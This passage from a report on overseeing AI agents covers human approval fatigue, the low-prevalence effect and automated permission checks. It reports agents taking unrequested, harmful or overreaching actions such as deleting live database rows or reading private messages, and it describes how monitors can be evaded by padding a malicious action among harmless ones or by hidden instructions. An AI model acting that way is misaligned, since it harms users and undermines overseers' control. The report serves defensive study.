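| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Yes | An unclear explanation leads people to accept more wrong answers |

The mazes provide the best evidence that a lack of clarity causes bad approvals, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong and presented the same information both clearly and unclearly. Hossain and colleagues' experiment with agents also supports this, because their best interface reduced approvals of unsafe actions far more than approvals of harmless ones.

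When an approver can't tell a bad request from a good one, her answer depends on other things, which may include how much she wants the task done, how familiar the window looks or which button stands out. These influences usually favour a yes, so people usually approve unclear requests. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that people say yes more often when they understand less. Some Android users turned down apps whose permissions they had misunderstood, and Chrome's new design made people refuse more often without much improving their understanding.

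Saying yes without understanding can even be sensible. Suppose the approver has no way to check a request. Let p be the share of such requests that are bad, B what the company gains from a good one and L what it loses from a bad one. Approving them all is better than refusing them all when

(1 − p) × B > p × L.

If 1 percent of requests are bad and each bad one costs $8,000, the expected loss is $80 per request. If paying a supplier on time is worth $200 to the company, approving every payment gains $198 on average against that $80 loss, so the reviewer should approve them all. If clearing out old build files saves only $5, she should refuse every time. Both policies are reasonable on these invented figures, but she would still approve the bad payments and refuse the harmless deletions. To avoid those mistakes, she needs information that distinguishes bad requests from good ones.

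### Where approving an agent's actions is different

Direct experiments with agents are still small. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which compares two ways of asking for permission, had 16 participants. The older consent research is therefore worth using, but an approver's position differs from a web user's in several ways.

The approver usually wants the task done, just as people installing an app or joining a social network want to finish doing so. Browser makers write warnings to discourage people from continuing, whereas an agent normally gives reasons for the action it wants approved. Approvers may therefore refuse less often than people who see a browser warning, even when the danger is the same.

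An agent also writes a new request each time. Millions of people see the same privacy policy or app permissions, so a few experts can read them and warn everyone else. Six of the 25 Android users in the interviews had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Usually only one approver sees an agent's request, so nobody else will catch what she misses. Google collected 7,537 survey responses to test the wording of browser warnings, but the company can't test each of an agent's requests in advance.

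The company can test the parts of a request that stay the same. It could design one form for all payments, with fixed places for the amount, the account on the invoice and the account in the contract, and have the software fill them in from its own records. It could then give several employees forms with some mismatched numbers and see whether they notice. An approver also has an advantage over someone reading a licence agreement, because she can ask the agent what a command will do. But the answer comes from the agent itself, so she should use it to decide what to check.

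Finally, refusing an agent's action often has a downside. Google could make leaving the site the prominent choice because leaving is nearly always safe. Making refusal the prominent choice would also suit a request to delete customer records, because the deletion can usually wait until someone has checked the list. It would not suit the monthly payroll, because a nervous approver who clicked the prominent button would leave employees unpaid.

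## How many requests one person can judge

Suppose the office agent makes 200 requests a day. If the approver spends two minutes on each, as the bookkeeper did on the payment, she needs six hours and 40 minutes. At ten seconds each she needs about 33 minutes, but ten seconds is too short to check a contract or phone a supplier.

People also judge each request less well when there are many of them. They respond less to something they have seen many times (habituation), and their judgement gets worse as they make more decisions in one sitting (fatigue). When few requests are bad, they miss a larger share of the bad ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

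Fatigue, habituation, and not expecting a problem can each occur without the others. An approver just back from holiday is rested, but she may still be habituated to a window she has clicked a thousand times. After four hours of varied, difficult contracts, she may be tired without being habituated. On her first request of the day, in a window she has never seen, she may still overlook a forged invoice because she doesn't expect one.

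### Habituation to a familiar window

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday the students downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a window listed the permissions the app wanted. The instructions told students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started, so the list in each window gave them enough information to decide correctly.

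At the start, students refused 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same window design refused 55 percent, while those who saw a window whose appearance kept changing, sometimes with animation, refused 76 percent.

Fatigue and rarity can't explain much of this decline, because the students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The students may have learned that the risky apps did no harm, but both groups could learn that, so the gap between the groups probably comes from the design.

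In the researchers' statistical model, each earlier warning multiplied a student's odds of refusing the next risky app by about 0.97. After 71 warnings, roughly what a student saw in three weeks, the odds had fallen to about a seventh of their starting value. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds. A separate experiment with brain scans and eye tracking found the same pattern over five days. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

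A company could therefore vary how its approval window looks. On a payment form, it would be safer to vary the colours around the two account numbers than to move the numbers, because a mismatch is easier to find when they are always in the same place.

### Fatigue and medication alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about prescriptions that could be dangerous, and doctors override most of the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 drug interaction warnings at one Saudi hospital and found that doctors overrode about 92 percent of them.

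An override isn't necessarily a mistake. In 33 percent of cases, doctors gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27 percent that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, the warning worked. Similarly, when an approver phones the supplier before approving a payment, the log shows only a "yes".

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used medical records to test two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload from the amount and complexity of the work, including the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other was desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. According to a summary in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30 percent with each additional alert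 during a patient's visit, and by 10 percent for every 5 percent increase in repeated alerts. If the 30 percent decline compounds, clinicians would accept the fifth alert about a quarter as often as the first (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

These figures don't isolate the effect of fatigue. The effect of repeated alerts looks more like habituation, and patients who trigger many alerts may be those whose risks the doctor already knows. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of alert systems, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. That study has a similar weakness, since it compared different nurses at one point in time, and it relied partly on their own reports.

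### People miss what they rarely see

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old breast-screening images into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Half the images showed cancer, but the researchers spread them over nine months, so only about 1 percent of everything the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours.

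| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy images reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Change in the odds of cancer after an all-clear | × 0.38 | × 0.16 |

The last row applies the approval formula to the first two rows. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers was too large to be. All six radiologists in the later session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in its normal work, so those seven were visible.

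The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in normal work, when the patients seemed real. Fatigue is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the radiologists did better in the session where they read 100 images in a row.

Laboratory experiments can vary how rare targets are while keeping the task the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted so that they needed more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not clearly change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller than the published one.

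The shift was stronger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "nothing here" was the correct answer. An approver who watches 300 harmless commands run without trouble gets similar feedback. Fast feedback can help her recognize bad commands, but it can also lead her to stop expecting them.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. Sixty people each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of this effect. The researchers couldn't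 control whose mind wandered or when, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied attention directly. If they are right, telling an approver to be stricter won't help much while she is thinking about something else.

A particular kind of dangerous request can be much rarer than bad requests overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An approver who rejects a badly worded email every week may likewise miss a fraudulent change of bank account that comes up once a year.

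Some of these misses are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, and that they catch many of these mistakes if they can change their answer. Approval software could therefore hold each approved action for a few seconds and show a "cancel" button. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that inserting known targets and giving people feedback on them also reduces misses. This is one reason to use planted tests.

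### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people approve an agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it judges too risky.

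The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 percent), and the automated check blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

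People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that it blocked. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0 percent with the software alone to only 89.6 percent. The commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too, though six is a small number to reason from.

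The experiment tested only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-refusal rate. For a rough illustration, you can borrow one from Claude Code's ordinary users, who refuse 3 percent of permission prompts. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by

(1 − 0.136) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.89.

If 1 percent of commands were dangerous before review, about 0.89 percent of the approved ones would still be dangerous. The two rates behind this estimate come from different groups of people, and some of the 3 percent presumably deserved refusal, so the result doesn't measure either group.

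Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue and habituation could both contribute to this decline, and the experiment can't separate them. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading may also have reached the fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones.

But the decline accounts for little of the overall failure. If testers had kept up their early performance throughout, they would still have approved 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable at catching them. The rarity of dangerous commands may matter more, since each tester saw one planted command among many ordinary prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were bad and volunteers refused 45 percent of those, but the tasks were too different to say how much of the gap comes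 from rarity.

### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer who could lose a week of her own work has more reason to read a command than a tester who may reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment can do real damage. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a developer would protect her own database. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that the testers' lack of interest would need to have had a very large effect to reverse the result.

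The figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret, because the approval rate depends on how many prompts are harmless as well as on how carefully users read them. If 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, a perfect approver would approve 99 percent. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent for the same product. The later figure could be higher because users became less careful or because the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

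Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single commands, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to ask for a change.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The percentages also leave out unflagged sessions. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode will look safer than it is.

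The company's usage data are better evidence that frequent prompts lead people to turn them off. Sixty-two percent of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Those sessions would probably have no check at all without an automated one.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't test that advice, because a developer who sees two such requests a week, both about her own system, is in a very different position from the testers.

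### When fewer requests catch more bad actions

Sending every action to a person seems like the safest policy, but it can let more bad actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests she has already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here r is the chance that she catches a bad request, ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is her capacity. Until she reaches C, she catches every bad request. After that, each request lowers r by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, until r reaches a minimum, r_min, of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches 90 percent of bad requests at the thirtieth request, 50 percent at the fiftieth, and 20 percent from the sixty-fifth onwards.

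Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases. Software gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without approval. Turan then tried different thresholds to see which let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity, C | Safest share of actions to send to her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
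|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, five of them bad, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If she reviews all 100, her reliability averages about 56 percent, so she catches 2.8 of the five bad actions on average. Now suppose software lets the 75 safest-looking actions run without review, and one of them is bad. She reviews the other 25 while still fresh and catches all four remaining bad actions.

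The improvement depends on how well the software sorts the actions. If it picked the 25 actions at random, they would contain only 1.25 bad ones on average. The reviewer would catch them all, but she would catch more by looking at every action. In this model, another request never makes her worse at judging the earlier ones, so sending fewer requests helps only if the software mostly removes harmless ones.

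Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. Turan also decided which actions counted as dangerous, and these make up two thirds of the set, a far larger share than an office approver would see. So the table doesn't show that a company should send 64 percent of actions for approval.

Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is especially generous. If the reviewer in the smaller example started out catching 17 percent of bad actions, like Anthropic's testers, she would catch fewer than one of the four on average.

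### How practitioners say they review

*Let the Agent Do It?* includes a survey in which 107 software practitioners described how they handle permission requests. They could choose more than one answer.

| What they said | Share |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
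| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The last two answers describe a sensible way to ration attention, as long as dangerous requests look dangerous or unexpected. A request to send report.csv to the auditor looks neither, even when the file contains the wrong data.

In interviews, practitioners described different pressures. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests, which sounds like habituation. Another called reading every request "exhausting". A third had three hours to deliver a piece of work, and planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. Redesigning the approval prompt wouldn't fix that shortage of time.

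These answers are self-reported, and they aren't fully consistent. Although 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 70.1 percent said in another question that they paid close attention to permissions. The respondents were also volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Suppose an approver has accepted the last 50 requests to delete temporary files. Software might then offer to allow all such deletions, or start allowing them without asking her. But if she stopped reading after the tenth request, the other 40 approvals are not evidence of what she wants. The company should ask her about the rule separately, when she isn't in the middle of another task.

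### Supervising agents may erode the skill it requires

Approvers can recover from a tiring day by resting, but they can also lose skill, which happens more slowly and is harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand work to an agent stop practising the skills they need to judge it. The idea goes back to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". As machines take over more of the work, their operators get less practice and know less about the situation, so they are least prepared when a machine fails and they have to step in.

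An experienced programmer who only reviews a coding agent's billing code may gradually forget how the billing system works. A new programmer who has always used an agent may never learn. Both may become more willing to accept the agent's explanation because they have less knowledge to check it against.

Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who approve an agent's actions. One study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that they would miss more errors in an agent's work six months later. The argument is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than for habituation or the rarity effect.

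One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply is stronger for someone supervising a new agent on unfamiliar work than for someone who checks the same payment form every day.

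Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because a person needs skill and attention to use them. For example, a clear diff doesn't help a reviewer who no longer knows what the billing code should do.

Sending the approver fewer requests could make this problem worse. If software settles all the routine cases, she gets less practice and sees only the difficult ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, move between assisted and unassisted work, and write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Writing down a view takes a minute, but writing one 600-line billing change by hand each month takes a programmer about 12 hours. The company therefore has to decide which work is important enough to keep someone who can still do it without the agent.

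## Sort the actions and choose a form of approval for each

The company can ask four questions about each kind of action and use the answers to choose a form of approval. A person doesn't have to review all 200 of the agent's daily requests.

| Question | Answer | What the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the approver see the fact that should decide the request? | Yes | per-action approval |
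| | After one check | a redesigned request that includes the result of the check |
| | No, and the harm would be permanent | no delegation |
| 2. Will harm show in time for someone to undo it? | Yes | review afterwards |
| | It will show late, but someone can still undo it | a small trial, then review afterwards |
| | No | approval before the action runs |
| 3. Is checking cheaper than doing the work? | Yes, for the approver | per-action approval |
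| | Only for a machine | an automated check |
| | No | plan approval, with evidence that the agent kept to the plan |
| 4. Do the requests fit the approver's attention? | Yes | no change |
| | No, and the right answer is always the same | a standing rule |
| | No, and the right answer varies | an automated check, or one approval for a group of actions |

Checking whether the approver can judge the requests comes before counting them, because an approver who can't find out who owns the bank account will do no better with ten minutes per request than with ten seconds. Some actions need two forms of approval, such as a person approving the plan and software running a test.

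If you refuse to delegate one action to an AI, you can usually still delegate other parts of the task. An agent that isn't allowed to delete customer records can still find the inactive ones and list them.

Suppose the approver can spare half an hour a day. At two minutes each, she can judge 15 of the day's 200 requests, so the other 185 must be handled another way. Software can group related actions into one decision. Wang and colleagues describe a research system, IsolateGPT, that does this to reduce the number of prompts while still showing each action.

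Standing rules save more time but are easy to make too broad. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each rule to a specific command, kind of input or resource, and never allowing all future actions of a given type. It also recommends using fixed rules, not a language model, to make the final decision about which actions count as risky, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a model that reads it.

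Sending the reviewer fewer routine requests also makes a deliberate attack harder. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, an attacker hid one malicious action behind harmless ones. When the software sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions got the malicious one through 40 percent of the time. When it sent 26 percent, the attack always failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

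### The six actions

| Action | Form of approval | Reason | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear old build files | Standing rule: software may move any file it can rebuild to a 30-day bin, and must ask about the rest | Software can check this cheaply, and people can restore the files | People often restore files from the bin, or ask for one after it has emptied |
| Email a client | Per-action approval of a redesigned request, with the team's planned date beside the promised one | Reading takes a minute, and nobody can unsend the email | The company sends corrections, or the team misses dates that the approver accepted |
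| Pay a new supplier $8,000 | Per-action approval by someone with authority to spend, with the account numbers from the invoice and the contract side by side | The comparison takes two minutes, and the money may be impossible to recover | A supplier asks for money that the log shows as paid |
| Merge a 600-line code change | Plan approval, then automated tests of the written requirements and an hour of examples | A full review takes about as long as writing the code | Customers report a fault that a check in the plan should have exposed |
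| Change a pricing rule | Plan approval for a trial on 5 percent of customers, then weekly review | The deciding fact doesn't exist yet, but the company can restore the old rule | The trial ends before customers react, or nobody opens the weekly figures |
| Delete customer records | No delegation of the permanent deletion: the agent hides the records, and a person deletes them after 30 days | Nobody can restore them without a backup, and the job is rare enough to do by hand | Staff need a record after its deletion, or the person deletes each list without opening it |

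These choices should change with the facts. Once the company has paid the supplier successfully, a standing rule could allow further invoices at the contract price to the same account. An invoice with a new account number would again need a person's approval.

### People who could set rules mostly chose "ask"

In August 2026, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared standing rules that users wrote themselves with two other designs. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant as it took 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

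One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For another group of 44, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the last group of 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

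| | Approve every action | Model asks about some | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between the rules and the model-assisted design is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time in such a short session.

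People asked to approve each action allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones and 40.4 percent of the overreaching ones. By the approval formula, a yes from them multiplied the odds that an action was overreach by 0.404/0.941, or about 0.43. Their approval was moderately informative, even though they spent only about eight seconds on each request.

The rules did worse mainly because most of them put off the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the 245 overreach actions back to participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

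The next table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the software asked them.

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model asks about some | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
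| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

Nearly everyone accepted the phone call. Without that call, the people asked to approve every action would have blocked 68 percent of the overreach. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, but someone who approved the call or the insurance may have wanted it. In that case, the approval gave the agent a permission it had lacked, and nothing went wrong.

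Other approvals look more like lapses. Before the day began, participants had said how they wanted an assistant to handle similar cases. Under the rule-writers' "ask" rules, the assistant requested approval for 56 actions of a kind the same person had said it should never take. The rule-writers approved 24.

The rule-writers approved all seven actions more often than the other groups did. Part of the difference arises because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests they would presumably have refused. But the 39.6 percent in the first table includes those automatic refusals and is still the lowest of the three. More than half of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the gap between rule-writing and approving every action was still 25 points among people assigned at random, so recruitment doesn't explain it either. Perhaps writing rules made people feel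 that they had already taken precautions, but the trial didn't test this.

People's choice of "ask" is understandable, because a rule against spending money would have stopped the airport ride along with the lounge pass. Narrower rules avoid this problem. For example, a user could allow messages to a roommate and still have the agent ask before writing to anyone new. Yan also suggests showing people examples of the requests that an "ask" rule would send back to them. But broad rules were only part of the problem. "Never" would have blocked both attempts to read private information without stopping any necessary action, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" there too, because they couldn't have known which actions were coming.

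### Why these people refused more than Anthropic's testers

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the people in the trial who had to review every action refused 59.6 percent of overreach. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single difference.

The most obvious difference is the wording. The trial described each action in plain English, including any amount or recipient, whereas the testers saw a command. The decisions also required different knowledge. You don't need any training to know whether you want an assistant to read your private messages, but you may need a lot to see what a command will delete.

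Bad requests were also far more common in the trial, at 7 of 18, than in the testers' sessions. But an even higher rate didn't seem to help people block more of them. In the model-assisted group, 7 requests in 10 were overreach, and those people blocked no more of it than the people who saw all 18 actions.

Nobody could lose anything real in either study, but the trial's participants were imagining their own money and messages, while the testers worked on code that wasn't theirs. The participants had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should post, buy or delete things they "didn't ask" for, which may have made them more alert to overreach. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers would have to show the same actions to two groups of similar people, with one group seeing plain descriptions and the other seeing commands.

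### What an automated check reads and how often it is wrong

In the trial's model-assisted design, people approved 46 percent of the overreach that the model had flagged. If the model had blocked all ten actions it flagged instead of asking for approval, no overreach would have run, but the participant would have lost three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Products that block actions automatically try to reduce the number of necessary actions they block.

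Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. Fixed rules first allow file reads and other actions that can't change anything, as well as edits to files inside the project. A separate language model judges the rest. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach it. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the model can't determine whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up.

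The model makes a quick first pass that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders only the actions it blocked. When it refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try something safer. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an example of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, a person would have had to answer 720 approval requests.

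| Check | Bad actions it let through | Acceptable actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17% of 52 real cases of overreach; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 0.4% of 10,000 actions in employees' work |
| Codex | 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach; 0.7% of artificial attacks through hidden instructions | at most about 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |

Both companies sell the products they tested. The 17 percent figure is also based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 percent. Anthropic later had an outside safety company, Apollo Research, attack the check and then strengthened it, which cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 percent. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled their reviewer into approving some commands, and that the reviewer isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

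A check that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command does. For example, "make clean" deletes whatever a project's build file specifies, which might be old build output or the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026) built a check called Caper that saves the state of a sandbox, runs the command there and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model refuses approval, Caper restores the saved state.

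The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a version in which the tool was harmless. Without the report, the model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless versions. With it, the model blocked 84.3 percent of the harmful commands and 1.0 percent of the harmless versions, so its approval multiplied the odds that a command was harmful by about 0.16. A typical decision took three seconds. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a sent email, and a tool that waits a week before doing damage would pass.

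The same report could improve a request sent to a person. An office manager who doesn't understand the command to clear the build folder can still read a list of the files it would delete.

The experiment also shows why someone other than the agent should review its actions afterwards. Another system showed the agent its changes after each command and left it to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3 percent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8 percent under Caper.

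### Keep a person for what she wants and what she may authorise

Software can detect what a command deletes, but it may have no way to determine whether the user wanted that. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

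Yang, Zhou and colleagues studied this gap with deliberately vague tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's. Across three coding agents, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help.

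The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Check | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after | Change in odds from an approval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | × 1.15 → × 0.08 |
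| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | × 1.02 → × 0.21–0.27 |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | × 1.13 → × 0.20 |

Before the change, all three checks led to approval without real scrutiny. One sentence made them useful, but the researchers wrote it using the answer key, whereas a real user would sometimes leave something out.

This suggests that a person should set the limits and software should apply them to each action. The best time to set them is before the work starts, perhaps while approving a plan, since Chen and colleagues found that plan-based supervision led agents to take fewer problematic actions. When the agents in the new study received the extra sentence themselves, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

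A company can't write one set of limits that suits every user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency, but would be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. They found that commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could neither inspect nor control.

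Software could try to predict what each user would approve. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their answers. It predicted 85.1 percent of answers correctly overall, and 94.4 percent of those it was most confident about. For people whose earlier choices it hadn't seen, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent. Software could use such predictions to suggest a rule for the user to confirm.

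But even a perfect prediction wouldn't give the agent authority. If software correctly predicts that the finance director would approve the $8,000, she still hasn't approved it, and the company can't hold her responsible for a decision she didn't make. She can delegate that authority in advance by writing a rule, which makes her responsible for the rule.

Some users of automated checks already keep certain decisions for themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed people at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the website of Anthropic's Claude. An engineer at Nuro lets the check handle all his own coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let it approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. The vendor chose these customers,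 so their choices don't show what most users do, but they fit Shi and DiFranzo's advice to put checkpoints before actions that are hard to reverse or affect someone other than the user.

### When an approval step pays for itself

An approval step costs review time, and it also stops some good work. It is worth having when

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × B.

The letters have the same meanings as in the earlier formulas, and the table below labels each of them.

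The costs and shares of bad requests below are invented. For the shell commands, the person's catch rate comes from Anthropic's testers, and the person's false-refusal rate comes from Claude Code's ordinary users. The check's rates for these commands are the published ones for Claude Code.

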